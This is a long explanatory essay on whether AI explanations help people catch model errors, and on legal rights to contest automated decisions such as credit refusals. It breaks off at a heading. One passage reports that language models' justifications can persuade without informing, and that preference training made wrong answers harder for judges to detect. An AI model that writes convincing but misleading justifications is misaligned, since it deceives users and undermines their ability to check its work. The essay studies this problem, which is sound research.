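Early experiments often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is this much more accurate, anything that makes people follow more of its advice will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot any of its errors.

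Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 per condition passed the screening and completed the task. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who got advice also saw the AI's confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument written by an expert for the logic questions.

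Adding an explanation to an AI's advice and confidence did not significantly change people's accuracy on beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and the AI 84%. People reached 89% with the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people found most of its mistakes obvious.

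In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays, and judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. A random half then saw a model's predictions alone, while the others also saw a heatmap of the areas the model had used.

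Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. One, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points:

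| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps undid at most a fifth of the damage done by the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had deliberately made the heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong. Clinicians might take more care with real patients than they did in the study's online survey, but they would also have less time.

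A smaller study also found little benefit from heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

### What it costs to check an answer

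Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, theorize that these disappointing results arise because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people weigh the effort of verifying against the effort of the alternatives. If both are right, an explanation should help when it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than solving the task would take.

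Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI named the wrong exit, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Another group got the same route in words ("left, up, right") and over-relied about as much as people with no explanation. So whether the route helped depended on how easily people could use it, not only on the information it contained.

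A calculation with invented times shows why the benefit would appear only in the large maze. Suppose that accepting a wrong exit costs as much as six minutes of a person's time. The AI is wrong one time in five, so accepting every answer costs an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 minutes. Someone who checks first needs to solve the maze only if the answer fails the check, which costs an average of

time to check + 0.2 × time to solve

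The table assumes that nobody makes a mistake when checking or solving. All costs are in minutes.

| Maze and explanation | Accept | Solve | Check, then solve if wrong | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 1.2 | 0.5 | – | Solve |
| Small, route drawn | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | Check |
| Large, none | 1.2 | 4 | – | Accept |
| Large, route drawn | 1.2 | 4 | 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05 | Check |
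| Large, route in words | 1.2 | 4 | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 | Accept |

People catch the errors in the small maze with or without a route, because the maze is so easy to solve. In the large maze, they catch them only if the route is drawn. Following the written directions would take half as long as solving the maze, but accepting the answer takes even less effort. For people to catch errors, an explanation therefore has to make checking easier than solving the task, and also worth the effort compared with accepting the answer.

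People should check an AI's output more when the stakes are higher, and a study of 114 participants by Vasconcelos and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants over-relied on the AI less when each correct answer in a large maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. The researchers had also predicted a benefit in the middle-sized maze but didn't find one, and they suggest that this maze wasn't hard enough.

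A route drawn through a maze is unusually easy to verify. An unbroken line from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right, and anyone can trace it with a finger. The proof holds even if the route isn't faithful to how the AI chose the exit, for example if the AI guessed and a different program drew the line.

A heatmap on an X-ray doesn't show whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose it highlights a patch of the left lung and the model's answer is pneumonia. The radiologist can see that the model used that part of the lung, but still has to decide whether the patch is pneumonia, fluid or a harmless shadow, just as they would without the model. If checking the answer takes as long as making the diagnosis, checking first never saves time, so the radiologist will either read the X-ray as usual or accept the answer unchecked.

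Jabbour and colleagues' biased models show that making an explanation easy to check isn't enough either. It takes only a moment to see that a heatmap highlights the bones when the question is about the lungs. That is a reason to ignore the model, though its diagnosis could still be right, since an 85-year-old with thin bones may well have pneumonia. But most of the harm from the biased models remained even when clinicians saw the heatmaps. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Everyone knows that a route can't go through a wall, but clinicians may not know what a heatmap should look like when a model is working properly.

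People can sometimes check an answer they could not have produced themselves. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 English speakers handwritten numerals in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each numeral came with a model's prediction and three training images of the predicted numeral, so participants could judge by eye whether the new image belonged with the others. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong.

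One group saw the training images most similar to the new image, according to the model. The other saw images closer to a typical example of the predicted digit, which made a mismatch easier to notice. The second group judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% in the first, and took about 13 seconds per image instead of 16. The second group was also more suspicious of wrong predictions and just as confident in right ones, yet both groups reported similar trust in the system. The result supports the theory, since better examples made checking faster and more accurate. But every participant saw examples, so the experiment did not measure how much they help compared with no explanation.

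### Explanations written by language models

Language models explain most of their answers without being asked, and they write fluently whether or not the answer is right. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw only the assistant's answer accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. The last column gives participants' own accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice.

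| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. Sources were more useful because people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

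Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but also gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. A reader can find this mistake with one division. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the result comes from only three questions, and participants still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations, despite the evidence against them on the screen.

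Models trained to reason at length before answering may also show the user that reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. The researchers gave five groups of 25 high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the paper's other results.

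| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Two-sided explanations are a promising way to help people decide whether to rely on an AI's answer, but they need a larger test. In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers. However, there were only about 100 wrong answers per group, so each percentage could be off by about 10 points. People who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements as those who saw both sides. They also accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and hardly any more wrong ones. These results don't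 support the paper's sharp conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helps, while reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade without informing.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that showing a model's reasoning can do harm. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire, with advice from a language model. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model saw the same ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. They knew the model didn't have this rating.

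The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the model's advice, 16.2 points among those who also saw a short version of its reasoning, and 15.0 points among those who saw a long version. Participants who saw reasoning also agreed with the model more often, in about 81% of cases instead of 77%. Similarly, a loan officer may know about a repaid debt that isn't in the file. The model's reasoning may be sensible given the file, so checking it for mistakes won't reveal the omission.

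The most favourable recent result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. A control group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

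Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to spot errors in the advice, but other results make this doubtful. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses, and those who saw only the diagnosis followed 25% to 31%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had also made its own diagnoses more accurate (80% instead of 75%), so the group that saw the reasoning received better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but its advantage over the diagnosis alone was no longer significant on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists, so following more of its advice would have helped here too.

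The list of five diagnoses was more clearly harmful when GPT-4's first choice was wrong. Radiologists who saw the list adopted that choice in 63% to 80% of such cases, so showing alternatives is evidently not enough to make people critical of the advice.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a judge can tell from a model's written justification whether its answer is right. It sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the justification. The score is the judge's average accuracy across the four groups, so a judge who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however good the model is.

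Among seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest scores. Further training could also make errors harder to see. After one small model was trained on replies that people prefer, judges caught only 60% of a difficult set of wrong answers, down from 72%. A more accurate model can still mislead users less often, even if they catch a smaller share of its errors. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and users catch half of the errors, 5% of its answers mislead them. If a better model is wrong 3% of the time and users catch only a quarter of the errors, about 2% mislead them.

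The judges in these tests were other language models, which agreed moderately well with 19 students on a sample of competition mathematics problems. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one. Language models that had to judge without time to reason improved from 55% to 85% when given a justification. This fits the idea that an explanation is most useful to someone who would struggle with the task alone.

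Rewording the justifications or adding expressions of confidence didn't help consistently. New information did help. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had the model compare its solution with other attempts at the same problem to reveal contradictions. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check.

### Confidence scores, sources and answering first

If the aim is only to decide which outputs to accept, a calibrated confidence score may work as well as an explanation, and it takes only a second to read. A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are right. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people who received AI advice with a confidence score did better than either people or the AI alone, and adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Everyone who received advice also saw a score, so it is unclear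 how much of the benefit came from the score.

If a model's confidence scores are calibrated, about ten of every 100 outputs scored at 90% are wrong, but a user can't tell which ones from the score. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, for this reason. Calibration also takes work. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's raw scores using separate data, and language models that state their confidence in words are often overconfident.

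Another option is to highlight the uncertain words in a reply. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment that compared this with a standing warning and with advice that only implied the answer. Palod and colleagues report that the measures reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice.

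Links to sources do better on factual questions because they let people check the answer. But 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people open more links. The sources in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate. Links to worse sources could do harm. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly.

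Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by having them answer first or wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more good advice. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In a study by Chen and colleagues, the model's displayed reasoning led participants to neglect what only they knew, even though they had all made their own decision before seeing the model's. Answering first may also make advice less helpful in medicine. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which advice improved diagnoses more when doctors received it before forming a first opinion.

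People can also learn from experience which advice to accept, if they find out how earlier advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were very good at persuading people to accept false answers to science questions. They were less persuasive when feedback had shown participants that the model was often wrong, but participants still adjusted far too little. Such feedback is rare at work. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

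## Contesting a decision: what the affected person must be told

A refused applicant may have information that neither the model nor the loan officer had, for instance that the debt in the file is wrong. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was mistaken, unlawful or unfair when the bank made it, and asking someone with the power to change it to do so. An applicant who seeks recourse instead takes the decision as given and changes their circumstances to get a better one next time. A person who is merely informed, for example that a computer program scored the application, may be unable to do either.

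In the loan example, the advice for recourse would be to pay off 2,500 of debt, which would raise the score from 8 to the pass mark of 10. But if the applicant's true debt is 12,000 rather than the 15,000 on file, they already qualify. An applicant who followed the advice would spend 2,500 to make up for the bank's mistake, and might be refused again if the wrong figure stayed on file.

### Four grounds for a challenge

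What an explanation must contain depends on what the person wants to argue.

| Ground | What the applicant might argue | What the applicant needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are wrong | "I owe 12, not 15." | The values the model used and where they came from |
| The rule is wrong or unlawful | "Debt shouldn't count this heavily." | Which factors count and by how much, the bank's evidence for them and, for some claims of discrimination, how the rule affects different groups |
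| The bank misapplied its rule | "By your own formula, I passed." | The rule, the values, the pass mark and the score, in enough detail to repeat the calculation |
| The bank ignored relevant circumstances | "My employer is about to repay half of this debt." | Everything the decision took into account, and whether anyone may depart from the rule |

If the bank's only explanation is "debt too high", the applicant knows which record to check. Once they see the figure of 15, they can contest it with a statement from their lender.

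The same explanation doesn't help an applicant challenge the weight of 0.8, because it doesn't include any weights. An applicant who knew the whole formula could work out that they would have passed with any weight up to about 0.67, and could then ask why the bank uses 0.8. Answering that would require the bank's records of who repaid, which no explanation of this one decision contains.

A misapplied rule can also stay hidden. Suppose the bank corrects the debt to 12, but a programmer has mistyped the pass mark as 11. The applicant scores 10.4 and is refused again for "debt too high". The explanation accurately describes a program that doesn't follow the bank's policy. Only someone who knows both the score and the official pass mark can spot the mistake.

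The applicant can also use those two numbers to judge whether a challenge is worth making. If the true debt is 14, the applicant can prove that the file is wrong and still fail, with a score of 8.8.

An applicant who wants to argue that the bank ignored relevant circumstances needs the full list of inputs. The reason "debt too high" doesn't show whether the bank considered the employer's promise. If the bank states that the formula uses only income and debt, the applicant can tell that the promise wasn't part of the score. Because the formula has no input for a promise, the challenge can succeed only if a person has the authority to overrule the score.

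### The Houston teachers

The central question in a 2017 Texas court case was whether teachers could check the scores used to evaluate them. The Houston school district rated its teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved compared with a statistical prediction. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS and treated the program's workings as a trade secret. The district used the scores in deciding whose contracts to end. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

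The district admitted that mistakes could occur, but told teachers it would not promptly correct a wrong score, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. The teachers' expert testified, and the district did not rebut, that nobody could check a score without the equations, the source code, and the program's decision rules and assumptions.

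In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the judge rejected the teachers' claim that their scores were too inaccurate to be a lawful basis for decisions. The US Constitution lets a public employer use a crude measure as long as it has a rational connection to a legitimate aim. But the Constitution also forbids the state to take away certain public jobs without a fair procedure. The judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and he let their claim that the procedure was unfair go to trial.

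The district settled before trial later that year and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The ruling is therefore a weaker precedent than a final judgment for the teachers would have been.

The judge did not order SAS to publish its program. He thought that a public body that makes such decisions with a secret algorithm should stop doing so, and that the company could keep its algorithm secret. A plain-language summary of what drove each score would not have resolved the teachers' complaint, because a clear summary can still describe a miscalculated score.

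### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if it needs them for a contract or has the person's explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), it must then let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

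Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the GDPR's introduction and not binding in itself. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely settled the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

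A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

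An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, then decided that the company had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to specify what she should receive. The expert's list included:

- the personal data behind each factor
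- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check that these were accurate, the expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, and that the main purpose of this right is to let them express their view and contest the decision. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how the company used them. Neither a complex formula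 by itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must provide an explanation even if the model is complex.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the bank might say that it would have approved the applicant with a debt of 12.5 or less, or with an income of 44 or more. These figures help the applicant decide whether an error in the file matters. The applicant can also infer part of the rule from them, since reducing debt by 2.5 has the same effect as raising income by 4. But the figures would not reveal the mistyped pass mark. With a pass mark of 11, the bank would give the debt limit as 11.25, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

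The judgment therefore helps people contest a decision on some grounds more than others. If they suspect the facts were wrong, the CJEU pointed out that they can already obtain their personal data under a different part of Article 15. If they suspect a rule was misapplied, the explanation has to describe what the company really did, but the court did not require enough detail for the person to recalculate the score. CK did get a right to an explanation of why the score the company had sent her differed from the one behind the refusal.

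A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data can't simply refuse to give one. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This procedure could have suited the Houston case, where checking one teacher's score involved other people's data as well as SAS's trade secrets. It works only if the authority or court can understand what it receives, and the Vienna court had needed an expert for that. The Austrian dispute, which began with a €10 phone contract, was also slow to resolve, with more than five years between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment.

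### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, so it may not apply when a person makes the final decision. A loan decision is not solely automated if an officer actually weighs each case and treats the score as one consideration among several. The CJEU narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment by treating a credit score as itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The gap remains where officers rely on scores less heavily.

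Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases. Under the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

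Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the requirements for high-risk systems. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date did not change, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone apply from that date.

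The right may have little practical force for now. The rule that classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already exists. The amended Act doesn't clearly settle this, but the bank's argument seems stronger, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed.

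If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules take effect, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its old credit model might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86, although it could still have to give one under the GDPR. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

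According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR right. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, is more optimistic. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it asks for official guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without being asked and give reasons whenever they refuse to explain.

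BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. An explanation of one decision is unlikely to reveal such breaches. "Debt too high" may be accurate even if the bank never tested its model. To learn about the testing, the applicant would need documents about the system, or a regulator that can inspect them.

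### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must explain refusals whether a person or a model made the decision. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which sets out the details. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not specific enough.

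The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation that requires these reasons to be accurate, also requires a lender to disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant, such as "age of automobile". But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, a notice may give the reason as "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's length of residence was too short.

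The bank in the example could therefore write just "debt". This is less than the CJEU requires for automated decisions in the EU, although the American applicant is more likely to receive it without asking. The applicant would still know to check the record of their debts. If that record came from a credit agency, another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to say so and gives the applicant a right to dispute inaccurate entries with the agency. Neither American law gives applicants a general right to have a person reconsider the loan.

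The CFPB stated in a 2022 circular that lenders must give applicants accurate and specific reasons even when they use "black-box" models, according to WBK's summary, *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. A 2023 circular added that lenders may not pick reasons from a sample form if these don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

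The legal duty did not change. Regulation B contains no exception for complex models, and the official interpretation still requires accurate reasons, so a lender can't defend a false reason by arguing that its model is hard to interpret. But applicants have lost a clear statement from the regulator that they could quote to a lender.

A separate change affects challenges to lending rules that disadvantage one group much more than another without mentioning the group, an effect American lawyers call disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, and that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the law.

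Many states still recognise such claims, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. In 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have disproportionately harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. A notice giving "debt" as the reason would help little in such a case, which depends on comparing outcomes across many applicants.

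### Does a right to contest imply a right to an explanation?

The CJEU derived the right to an explanation largely from the right to contest. The argument has four steps:

1. A person has a right to contest the decision.
2. That right is worth little unless the person has a realistic chance of getting a wrong decision corrected.
3. To have that chance, the person must be able to identify what is wrong with the decision.
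4. They can't identify what is wrong without knowing the reasons for it.

The person therefore needs an explanation. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says that what people need to see depends on the underlying right. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, while someone with a right against discrimination needs to see the factors behind the decision.

The third step is open to objection. A student who disputes an exam grade can ask another examiner to mark the paper without seeing the first grade. Neither needs to know what mistake the first examiner made. Similarly, a refused borrower could submit fresh documents to an independent loan officer, who would see a debt of 12 and approve the loan. Nobody would have to explain the model. This is a realistic alternative because Article 22(3) already includes a right to human intervention.

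For this to work, the new reviewer has to be independent and have better evidence. A reviewer who works from the same file will see the same wrong debt. Unless the bank asks for every document again, the applicant has to know which one to bring. A reviewer who sees the original score may also defer to it, as clinicians in Jabbour's experiment deferred to biased models.

Fresh review also leaves the rule in place. If the bank's formula wrongly penalises a type of debt, a second officer can overturn the refusals of applicants who complain, but the formula will still penalise other applicants with that debt. Some decisions are also hard to make afresh. A head teacher can judge teaching by watching a lesson, but nobody can estimate that way how much a teacher raised test results compared with a statistical prediction.

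These replies don't fully restore the argument. An applicant with the wrong debt on file mainly needs to see the file, and a right of access to data would allow that without any explanation of the model's reasoning. An independent expert could check a calculation for the applicant, as the teachers' expert tried to do in Houston. A right to contest therefore requires that the affected person learn enough to decide whether to object and what evidence to bring, and that someone with the power to correct the decision be able to examine the rest. The ground of the challenge and the quality of the independent review determine how much the person must be told directly.

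### Do explanations lead to more appeals, or more successful ones?

There is little direct evidence about which explanations help people contest a decision successfully. Researchers would have to compare people who received different explanations of real decisions, and count how many appealed and how many won. Most research measures opinions instead. In a 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people judged fictional loan decisions, so none of them had a real refusal to appeal. They rated the information they received as fairer when the decision was explained, and the procedure as fairer when the decision could be contested.

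Some evidence suggests that people can correct wrong facts once they see them. In a 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with help from the researchers. About a quarter found errors that might have affected their credit scores, and four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report. The score changed for slightly more than one in ten of all participants. But the participants saw their data rather than an explanation of a decision, and they had expert help that few refused applicants have.

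Giving reasons doesn't seem to be enough to make appeals common. American insurers that run private Medicare plans must state why they refuse to cover a treatment. The health policy organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 10% of refusals in 2022, and that 83% of these appeals succeeded at least partly. Many of the uncontested refusals may have been wrong too, though people probably appeal when they have a strong case. The figures don't show how many people would have appealed without the stated reasons.

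An explanation can help by discouraging appeals that would fail, so more appeals are not necessarily an improvement. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and every justified appeal succeeds. If 10% of the wrongly refused and 10% of the others appeal, the bank handles 100 appeals and corrects 10 mistakes. If better explanations led 30% of the wrongly refused and only 5% of the others to appeal, the bank would handle 75 appeals and correct 30 mistakes. A lender could test this by sending refused applicants one of two letters at random, each with a different explanation. It would also have to re-examine a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, to estimate how many mistakes each letter had left uncorrected.

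## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that organisations tell people the smallest change to their data that would have altered the outcome. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. A bank that gives one doesn't have to disclose how its model works, and the applicant doesn't have to understand the model. The EU court made a similar suggestion, that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

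### Finding the smallest change

The method searches for an altered input x′ that produces the desired output y′ and stays as close as possible to the original input x. It does this by minimising over x′, and maximising over λ, the quantity

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model. The first term penalizes missing the target output, and the second is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ weights the first term. The program raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to the target.

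The distance adds up the changes, after dividing each one by how much that feature varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. If five customers owe 6, 8, 10, 12 and 30, the median debt is 10. The distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 20, and their median is 2. The customer who owes 30 barely affects this figure, which would still be 2 if they owed 300. Adding up absolute rather than squared changes also tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features.

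The refused applicant in the loan example is 2 points short of approval. Either raising their income by 4 or lowering their debt by 2.5 would have been enough.

| Median absolute deviations | Distance if income rises by 4 | Distance if debt falls by 2.5 | What the bank tells the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 10, debt 2 | 0.4 | 1.25 | "You needed an income of 44" |
| Income 10, debt 10 | 0.4 | 0.25 | "You needed a debt of 12.5" |

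Both statements are true of the same model. Which one the applicant hears depends on how widely debt varies among the people in the bank's data, not on whether this applicant could more easily earn more or repay a debt. If the deviation for income stays at 10, the explanation switches once the deviation for debt passes 6.25. A bank might pass that threshold just by calculating the deviations from all applicants instead of only its existing borrowers.

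The deviations in the first row show the effect of λ most clearly. At λ = 1, the best compromise is an income of 43.8, which scores 9.9 and is still refused. At λ = 10, it is 43.98, which scores 9.99. The search result gets closer to 44 as λ grows.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance matters with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the answers were:

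| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, not scaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, divided by the median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first answer is useless, because American grade averages normally stop at about 4. All three answers changed the student's race, which is good evidence that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result. They expect large-scale statistics to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

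### Recourse without contestation

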